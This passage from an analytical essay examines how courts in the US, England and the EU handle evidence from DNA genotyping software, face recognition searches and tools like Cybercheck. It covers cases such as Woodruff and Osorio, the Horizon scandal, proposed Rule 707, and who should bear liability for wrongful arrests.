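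The court ordered the prosecution to give the defence access under a protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it. It told judges deciding such requests to consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property, and any other circumstances of the case. A judge had to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable enough to put before a jury, and the court thought nobody could do so properly without an independent check that the code did what the company said.

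Cybergenetics argues that running a program on samples with known contributors tests all of it, including the code. This works well for faults that affect many results, but if a fault affects only one mixture in 500, a validation study of 300 mixtures has a 55 per cent chance of including none that trigger it. Even when a study does include one, the fault may go unnoticed, because a mixture has no single true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's answer. Reading the code is not enough either, since perfectly written software can still use a poor statistical model. Ideally, a defence expert needs to both run the program on test samples and read its code.

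### The undisclosed step in New York's program

New York City's medical examiner wrote a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in more than 1,300 cases starting in 2011. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, ordered the office to give the code to lawyers for Kevin Johnson, who was charged with possessing guns.

Nathaniel Adams, the defence's software expert, found a step that the laboratory had not described in its published accounts of the method. The program left a stretch of DNA out of its calculation, without telling the user, if the versions found there together made up at least 97 per cent of those in the population. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence against Johnson. The office defended the program but replaced it with STRmix in 2017, for reasons it said were unrelated. Later that year Caproni lifted the protective order at the request of the news organisation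 ProPublica, which published the code.

A team led by Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University then tested the hidden step and found that it changed the calculation for 104 of 439 test samples, pushing results towards including people who had not contributed DNA. This doesn't prove that anyone was wrongly convicted, since a moderate change to an enormous ratio makes little difference. But the fault affected nearly a quarter of the samples and outsiders had not noticed it in five years of casework, which is good evidence for the New Jersey court's view.

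Commercial programs have had coding errors too. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that an error in STRmix had affected likelihood ratios in 60 cases, though its developers called the effect minor.

### The other faces on the list

Courts have also split over face searches. In 2015 undercover officers in Jacksonville, Florida, bought $50 of crack cocaine from a stranger and photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the picture through the state's shared face database and sent detectives Willie Lynch's name. She later testified that the program had given his photograph one star and that she didn't know how many stars were possible.

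Lynch said that police had the wrong man, and asked for the photographs of the other candidates. American prosecutors have to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, but courts overturn a conviction over a failure to do so only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the outcome. In 2018 a Florida appeal court ruled against Lynch, who was serving eight years, because he couldn't show that the other candidates looked like the dealer, and so couldn't show that their photographs would have helped him. But he would almost certainly have needed the photographs to show that. The court also relied on the jurors' own comparison of the officers' pictures with Lynch. Like the contractor's choice of Robert Williams, though, that comparison wasn't independent of the search.

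In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga*, which concerned an armed robbery at a phone shop. A first search in New Jersey found no match. The New York police then ran their own search, which returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him out of photo line-ups. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defence details of the program and its error rates, the original and edited images, the candidate list, the database settings and the analyst's qualifications.

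Knowing about a face search changes how much weight the witnesses' evidence deserves, though prosecutors often argue that the search is irrelevant at trial because the jury will hear only from the witnesses. In Cole's case, the neighbour's identification had a likelihood ratio of 20 by itself and 2 after the face search. Jurors who never learn about the search will give the line-up ten times the weight it deserves.

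### Cybercheck

Defence lawyers did question one tool, Cybercheck. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, said that the program searched public information online, linked it to a person's devices and accounts, and worked out where that person had been at a given time. The accuracy stated in its reports was usually above 90 per cent. Police in several American states bought the reports, and prosecutors used them in murder cases.

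The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified as the expert. He would not disclose the code and said the program did not keep the data behind its conclusions, so nobody could repeat an analysis or check whether a phone had been where the report put it. Defence lawyers also found no published test of the program on cases where the true location was known, and without such a test nobody can calculate an accuracy rate.

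In Akron, Ohio, lawyers for Phillip Mendoza, who was accused of murder, said they had found two nearly identical Cybercheck reports. Both put him at the scene at the same time of day, but one put him there on a different date from the shooting. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence. In another Akron murder case, the judge excluded the Cybercheck reports because Mosher refused to hand over the code.

Other courts had already admitted Cybercheck in trials that ended in convictions. The prosecution's expert witness in those trials was also the software's seller, and no independent scientist could check his testimony.

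### Rule 702 and the missing expert

American federal courts test expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and many states have similar rules. The side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Following *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use and how widely specialists accept it.

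In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeal court applied these questions to STRmix. The program had given a ratio of 49 million for a man whose DNA made up about 7 per cent of a three-person mixture on a gun, roughly eight or nine cells' worth. The trial judge thought this was too little DNA for a reliable result and excluded it. The appeal court reversed because scientists had tested, reviewed and widely accepted the program, and it left the remaining doubts for cross-examination. Passing Rule 702 therefore lets a jury hear a method's result but doesn't establish that the result is right. Defendants then have to rely heavily on cross-examination, which often had little effect in the mock-jury experiments.

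Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it may not apply if no expert testifies. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, describes this problem in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). He gives the example of a face recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

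The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The first draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales.

### Objections from every side

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department voting against, according to the law firm Proskauer. Public comment opened on 15 August 2025 and closed on 16 February 2026. According to Furman's report, three of the 59 written comments received by the deadline supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

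The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covers too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that the rule would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts now routinely admit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which is usually on the other side from plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. It also thought the rule would encourage unreliable evidence by letting lawyers present it without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the specialists needed to meet the rule or to fight over it.

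Prosecutors and defenders disagreed about whether parties were already offering AI evidence without experts. The Justice Department's representative told the committee that they were not, that judges could already require an expert, and that the department would prefer no Rule 707 at all. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that copies a phone, which may need no expert, from one that analyses the copy to find patterns or infer relationships between people.

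Owens's distinction is good, because the second kind of program does an analyst's job. The Justice Department's argument is weaker than it sounds, because if such evidence is rare, the rule will rarely apply and will impose little burden. The better argument against the rule is that lawyers would spend time and money disputing which programs it covers.

The committee rewrote the draft in response. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", ordinarily requires an expert to explain why the system is reliable, and obliges the side offering the evidence to give fair notice. An accompanying note suggests what a judge should look at, including:

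- whether the training data represents the population in the case
- whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions
- what records it keeps and deletes, and whether the output can be reproduced
- whether the other side and independent evaluators can get access to it

This is close to the list that Cole's solicitor would draw up, and Cybercheck would have done badly on most of it.

### The October meeting

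On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed unanimously to study the new draft further instead of publishing it. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the federal rules, took no action on Rule 707. The next step was a discussion with technical experts and trial lawyers in October. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the discussion was to examine whether the rule was necessary and to consider a separate draft on deepfakes.

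The meeting, held on 15 October according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, does not appear to have produced a draft ready for publication. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, online by early November, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. It attributes the delay to worries about the burden on lawyers and to the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on 5 January 2027. Even if the committee revived the rule and published it that summer, the rule would take effect no earlier than December 2029 on the usual timetable.

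Bellin proposes using the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true. An officer who repeated ChatGPT's opinion would then presumably face the same objection as one who repeated a neighbour's gossip. According to Furman's report, the rule probably doesn't apply, because it exists to make the original speaker face cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Judges could extend the rule to programs without waiting for a new one, but courts would probably disagree.

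Neither solution would have helped Angela Lipps or Robert Dillon. Rules of evidence mostly govern trials, so they don't apply when a detective follows a lead or a judge signs a warrant, and they rarely matter to someone who pleads guilty.

### When the court presumes that the computer was right

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common law presumption in England and Wales that computers work properly. The prosecution therefore doesn't have to show that the software works unless the defence first finds a reason to doubt it.

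Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000. At the time, the Post Office was equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting program made by Fujitsu.

Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, accused the people who ran its branches of theft, fraud and false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions.

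One of those convicted was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults and got only some of them. In the weeks before her trial in 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a fault that had produced false figures at dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

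Horizon worked properly for most branches on most days, which is why the presumption looked reasonable. But prosecutors saw only the branches where money seemed to be missing. To take invented figures, if 1 per cent of 10,000 branch managers steal in a given year and the software shows a false loss at 0.5 per cent of branches, there would be 100 real losses and 50 false ones. A third of the managers under investigation would be innocent, even though the software was right about 99.5 per cent of all branches.

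The presumption also means that the defence needs evidence only the other side has. Misra could prove that Horizon was faulty only with records held by the organisations that said it was sound. Defendants whom police investigate because of a face search or a phone-analysis program may be in the same position, especially if no expert is available to answer questions about the software.

### Proposals for reform

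Bringing back section 69 might not help much. Fujitsu's employees told courts that Horizon was reliable, so somebody would probably have signed a certificate saying so. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated. "Working properly" is also the wrong test for a program that gives a probability or a ranking, because a face search may return an innocent lookalike while working as its makers intended.

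A better rule would require the party relying on the software to disclose its known faults, error logs and test results before the court presumed the software reliable. Prosecutors would object to doing this for every email and spreadsheet, so the law would have to define which programs it covered. The American committee has had the same difficulty defining the scope of Rule 707.

The ministry's call for evidence ran from January to April 2025 under Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026. After the call closed, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform and said the presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission. The ministry does not appear to have announced a change since, and the presumption still applies.

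People convicted on the basis of Capture, an accounting program that some Post Office branches used before Horizon, are still trying to clear their names. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that those convictions were unsafe.

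## Who should answer when the tool was wrong?

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue suing Detective Ryan Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Police in the city of Florence had jailed Osorio in 2024 after a face search matched him to a man who tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he wasn't at the bank at the time.

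Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech, citing Reuters. Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Meredith denied him immunity at this stage. He saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have approved the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

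Osorio hasn't won yet. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit this early assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer had nothing except the match, and that Kilmer left the weak points out of the application deliberately or recklessly rather than carelessly. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and can appeal, or claim immunity again once both sides have exchanged evidence.

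### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

Fifteen months earlier, a judge in Michigan had ruled for the detective in a similar suit. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes the steps that led to her arrest. A search using a still from petrol station video returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to one, an analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. Another detective put an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff in a line-up, and the victim picked her. Detective LaShauntia Oliver then wrote the warrant application, a police captain approved it, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. Of these eight officials, Woodruff sued only Oliver.

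A valid arrest warrant is usually a complete defence. Woodruff therefore had to prove that Oliver knowingly or recklessly included a false statement in the warrant application or left out a fact, and that the error mattered. To decide whether it mattered, a court removes the false statement or adds the missing fact, then asks whether the corrected application would still show probable cause.

Oliver had read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on the upper right arm, and had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video. Judge Judith Levy thought that leaving this out may have been negligent but not reckless. She also thought the omission didn't matter enough, because the record didn't give the tattoo's size and the video might not have shown it.

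Woodruff also argued that Oliver should have investigated further, since a drive to her house would have revealed the pregnancy. Levy found no law requiring this of an officer who doesn't already know of evidence that the suspect is innocent. That gives detectives a bad incentive to leave alibis unchecked, because they risk being sued for hiding an alibi only if they have found that it holds up.

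The Michigan and Kentucky rulings differ less than they seem to. Woodruff's case had reached a later stage, where she needed evidence rather than just allegations, and the police had a victim's identification as well as the search. Levy didn't decide whether the search had tainted the line-up. The ACLU had argued in support of Woodruff that it did, but Woodruff's own side declined to adopt that argument.

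The judges do seem to disagree about immunity. Levy wrote in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had it anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned her. Under that approach, the first people whom police wrongly arrest after a face search lose their suits because they have no earlier case to cite. The Kentucky ruling may now warn other detectives, though one trial judge's decision at an early stage carries limited weight.

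A detective who loses a civil rights suit rarely pays the damages personally. The American law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that governments had paid 99.98 per cent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in such suits against police.

### Suing the city

The city decides more than the detective does. It chooses which program to buy, what threshold to set, who gets training and what officers must do before an arrest. American cities can't claim qualified immunity, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Monell* (1978), a city isn't liable just because it employs the officer. The plaintiff has to show that the city's policy or settled custom caused the violation, or that the city's failure to train its officers caused it and amounted to deliberate indifference to people's rights.

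When Michael Oliver sued Detroit over a false match, the city argued that he hadn't shown any such policy or custom. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the city withdrew its request for judgment in March 2024 and the case settled that August. The Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reports that Robert Williams settled with the city for $300,000. Settlements compensate the victim but don't establish what a city must do to avoid liability.

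Written rules can shift blame from the city to the officer. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy treats face search only as a source of leads. If so, the policy is evidence against Kilmer, but the city could also cite it to show that any violation went against its rules. One version of the Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023), a policy for police departments, states that it doesn't create "a higher duty of care" towards outsiders who sue. Under that version, a breach can lead only to internal discipline, and Kentucky League of Cities (2025) adds criminal charges as a possible consequence. An officer must follow such a policy, but the policy itself gives no right to compensation to a person she arrests in breach of it.

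A rule that officers ignore doesn't protect many suspects either. The ACLU of Maryland told the state police that in most of the known wrongful arrests, officers had been warned that the search result wasn't enough and made the arrest anyway.

### Laboratories, expert witnesses and prosecutors

A forensic laboratory chooses its genotyping program's settings, tests the program and decides how to word the result. Since October 2023, a legally binding code in England has required laboratories doing DNA work to validate their methods, and a regulator can order a laboratory to stop work that endangers justice. The United States has no national equivalent.

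In the United States, *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983) bars federal civil rights suits against witnesses, including forensic scientists, over their trial testimony, even if they lied. Prosecutors can still charge them with perjury. The rule exists because witnesses who feared lawsuits might refuse to testify or shade what they say. An analyst who invents a result before trial has only qualified immunity. But one who carelessly estimates the wrong number of contributors to a DNA mixture will probably face no civil rights claim, because negligence doesn't violate the Constitution.

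Prosecutors have the widest protection. Since *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), American courts have given them absolute immunity for bringing charges and presenting a case, even if they knowingly use false testimony. They lose it when they do a detective's job or personally swear to the facts in a warrant application. If they withhold favourable evidence, the defendant usually has to appeal rather than sue.

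This matters because a prosecutor can end a mistaken case when police cannot. Oliver saw as soon as she met Woodruff that police had the wrong woman. She told a superior and the magistrate, who said that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. She said she told the prosecutor the next morning, 17 February 2023. Ten days later, a different prosecutor told the court he had no information about a mistake. The charges remained in place until 7 March.

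Judges have absolute immunity too, though they can refuse to act on a weak application if they know what is wrong with it. Henderson (2026) reported in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* that an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a drink-driving suspect after learning that the officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report. The judge could take this into account because somebody had disclosed the use of the tool.

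### The company that made the program

Clearview AI's disclaimers describe its results as investigative leads. In a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, police used a Clearview match to get a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home. In *State v. Tolbert*, a brief by defence and civil liberties lawyers, Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues argue that the detective left out the disclaimer and presented the match as a positive identification. The trial judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant and threw out the evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

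The disclaimer is true, and a judge who had read it might have refused the warrant. It also protects the company, which can say it warned customers not to treat a match as proof if an officer does so and arrests the wrong person. Wrongly arrested people rarely seem to sue the vendor. Robert Dillon's suit, according to the ACLU, names the city of Jacksonville Beach, two individuals and the sheriff, but not the program's maker.

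American product-liability law makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, often without proof that it was careless. It fits these cases badly because courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the bail-scoring tool that judges also tried in Dane County, because a man released under it had allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeal court rejected the claim, partly because it held that information and recommendations aren't products. In 2025 a Florida judge let a product-liability claim proceed against the maker of a chatbot, so the law may be changing.

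Product liability is also a poor fit for months spent in jail, because it mainly covers physical injury and property damage. The defect is hard to identify too, since a face search can return an innocent lookalike while working as designed.

Even a plaintiff who finds a real fault has to connect it to her own case. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* describes the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine used in several American states. An expert who read its code counted 19,500 errors, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. The court still allowed the readings as evidence, partly because he couldn't say with reasonable certainty that an error had produced a false reading in the case before it. It did order changes to the program.

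The chapter argues that independent examiners should test a program for such faults before anyone uses it in a criminal case, much as new drugs are tested, and should keep the company's secrets. A 2021 bill in Congress would have required testing and ended trade-secret protection for these programs in criminal cases, but it didn't pass. Independent testing could catch a fault that affects many cases, which one defendant's lawsuit rarely will, but it wouldn't stop a police department from setting a careless threshold.

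### What European law will require

The European Union has gone further than the United States in giving duties to both makers and users. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The list in Annex III includes systems that identify people at a distance from their faces and AI that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. An example of evidence evaluation from the European Commission is software that checks whether CCTV footage offered as evidence has been altered.

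It is less clear whether a program that summarises a case file counts. The Act exempts a listed system that only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A maker could claim this exemption on the grounds that a summary only prepares for the detective's assessment. But a summary that leaves out a witness has already affected that assessment, so the exemption would be a poor fit.

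The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and state its accuracy. The system must keep automatic logs. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it, and to enable them to stay aware of "automation bias". The police force, as the user, must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

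Experiments on deference suggest that simply being aware of over-reliance won't achieve much. Article 14 sets a stronger rule for identifying people at a distance, requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National law can exempt police where this rule would be disproportionate. Extra reviewers also didn't help Woodruff, even though three people in Detroit's own unit had chosen, reviewed or confirmed the match.

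In the text on myctrl.tools, Article 26 also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the output of a retrospective face search. A force might satisfy this by having an officer look at the two photographs, but that check adds very little. Police must also report each year on their use of such searches, according to SpringLex (2024).

None of these duties applies to police tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for law enforcement systems, according to National Law Review. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarifies which systems qualify for this grace period.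 A police force that installs a face search tool in 2026 may therefore not have to meet the standards for years.

The Act also doesn't compensate anybody. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large firm) for breaking the high-risk rules, and each country decides whether to fine its public authorities. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people sue over harm from AI, then withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on product liability, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, so a wrongly arrested man would have to show that the arrest had caused one of these harms.

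### Britain has softer rules and easier lawsuits

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and Jorgensen and colleagues describe the British approach as sector-led and mainly voluntary. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithms they use, but police forces don't have to, and only two police records had appeared by 2025. PoliceAI promised a public register of the forces' tools, with a first version in autumn 2026, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). The Northumbria researchers also want national evaluation of tools other than face search. People could learn from a register which tools a force uses, but not whether one contributed to their own arrest.

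Suing the police is simpler than in the United States. A chief constable is legally responsible for the wrongful acts of officers on duty, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that a policy caused the mistake. There is no qualified immunity. In a claim for false imprisonment, the police have to show that the arrest met the legal test of reasonable suspicion and necessity.

That test protects a careful officer who is wrong. If the detective in the burglary case had a good likeness, a nearby address and Cole's work in the street, a court might well find her suspicion reasonable, and Cole would get nothing even if he were innocent. Claims against prosecutors are harder still, because English courts have generally held that the Crown Prosecution Service owes defendants no duty of care, and a claim for malicious prosecution requires proof of malice.

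### The nearest human

A program can't pay damages or be dismissed. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) raises the concern that police rely on systems with no agency of their own, and considers who should be accountable when they do. British policy gives the simplest answer, that the person who makes a decision is responsible for it, and the College of Policing's rule for officers using Copilot accordingly ends with the word "Own".

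There is a good case for holding the detective responsible. She is often the last person who can prevent the harm, and she has information about the suspect that the program doesn't have. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to check it. The rule also works even if nobody understands the code.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known objection in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in automated systems the human operator can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the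 early blame fell on the operators.

Woodruff's case partly fits this. Oliver was the only person left to sue, although others had reduced 73 faces to one and the court had no evidence of how they did it. She was also the first to recognise the mistake, and she tried to undo it. But she had read the record that mentioned a tattoo. Two days after Woodruff's release, Oliver applied for a warrant for Woodruff's phone records, stating that she had probable cause without mentioning the tattoo or the pregnancy.

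Osorio's allegations don't fit Elish's argument well, because a detective doesn't need to understand neural networks to tell a judge that a face search is his only evidence. The argument is therefore grounds for excusing people who work with a bad system only to the extent that they lacked the information, time or authority to reject its output, and somebody has to establish this for each decision.

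### Five chances to stop one mistake

Suppose Cole is innocent and the case against him doesn't include the blood. He was at a hotel in another county on the night of the burglary. Police arrest him, a prosecutor charges him, and he spends eight weeks in custody before his solicitor finds the hotel's records. Five people or organisations could have prevented this.

| Who | What went wrong | What would have prevented it |
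|---|---|---|
| The program's maker | Its tests showed many more false hits when the face in the picture was small, but the manual didn't mention this | A warning on the screen, or a refusal to run the search |
| The police force | It lowered the threshold to get more leads and never counted the wrong ones | A higher threshold, and a rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest |
| The search operator | She sent the detective only Cole's name | Sending the full list, with a note that the picture was poor |
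| The detective | Cole mentioned the hotel in his interview, and she didn't ring it | One phone call |
| The prosecutor | The file said that police had "identified" Cole from the video, and he didn't ask how | One question |

It is fair to blame the detective for the charge, because a phone call would have been the easiest way to prevent it. But she could have made that call only after Cole told her about the hotel, when he was already under arrest. She also couldn't have known what the maker's tests had found. If the force disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next detective will receive an equally unreliable name from the same kind of picture.

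Strict liability means that someone must pay for a harm even if nobody proves fault. To see how it would change behaviour, suppose that the force runs 1,000 searches a year, that four end like Cole's, and that each of those four does £50,000 of harm, or £200,000 in total. A rule requiring independent evidence would take £60,000 of detectives' time and prevent three of the four, avoiding £150,000 of harm, so the force should adopt it.

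Suppose that only one victim in ten wins compensation, because the others can't prove fault or never learn about the search. The errors then cost the force £20,000 a year. The rule would save the force £15,000 and cost it £60,000, so a force that looked only at its own budget would reject the rule. If the force had to pay all four victims, it would accept it. Police chiefs don't think only about budgets, and the damages ultimately come from taxpayers, so the real effect of making the force pay would be weaker. But it would still give someone in the force a reason to count the false leads.

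Making the program's maker pay for everything would work less well. The maker would have to add about £200 to the price of each search to cover the £200,000, yet it doesn't control the threshold, the training or the phone call to the hotel. It might respond usefully by locking the threshold or blocking poor pictures, but it might also stop selling to police forces, including careful ones. If the on-screen warning would prevent one case in four, the maker should answer for failing to give it, since nobody else knew what its tests had found.

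The force should pay the innocent person first, without requiring proof of fault, and then recover some of the money from the maker if the maker hid a known weakness or supplied a faulty program. Cole would then not have to work out which of the five failed him. Forces are also better placed than he is to demand test results and to refuse contracts that put all the risk on the buyer. Detectives should face discipline or a lawsuit for concealing or ignoring evidence, but not for trusting a tool their force had told them to trust.

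Strict liability could tempt a force to hide the search and credit the arrest to a witness, so it would work only if every search were logged and the defence could see the log. It could also discourage searches that catch burglars. But on these figures each search already does £200 of harm to innocent people, and at present people like Cole bear most of it.

A harder objection is that it seems unfair to compensate only the victims of software, since an innocent man jailed because of a mistaken eyewitness suffers just as much as Cole. Germany avoids this problem by paying people for time in custody when a court acquits them or the case against them is dropped, whatever caused the mistake, with some exceptions. In 2020 it set the rate for non-financial harm at €75 a day. Angela Lipps is suing Fargo after nearly six months in jail. A claim under the German system would be easier to make than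 any she has now, but it would bring her less than €14,000 for her time in jail, plus any financial losses she could prove.
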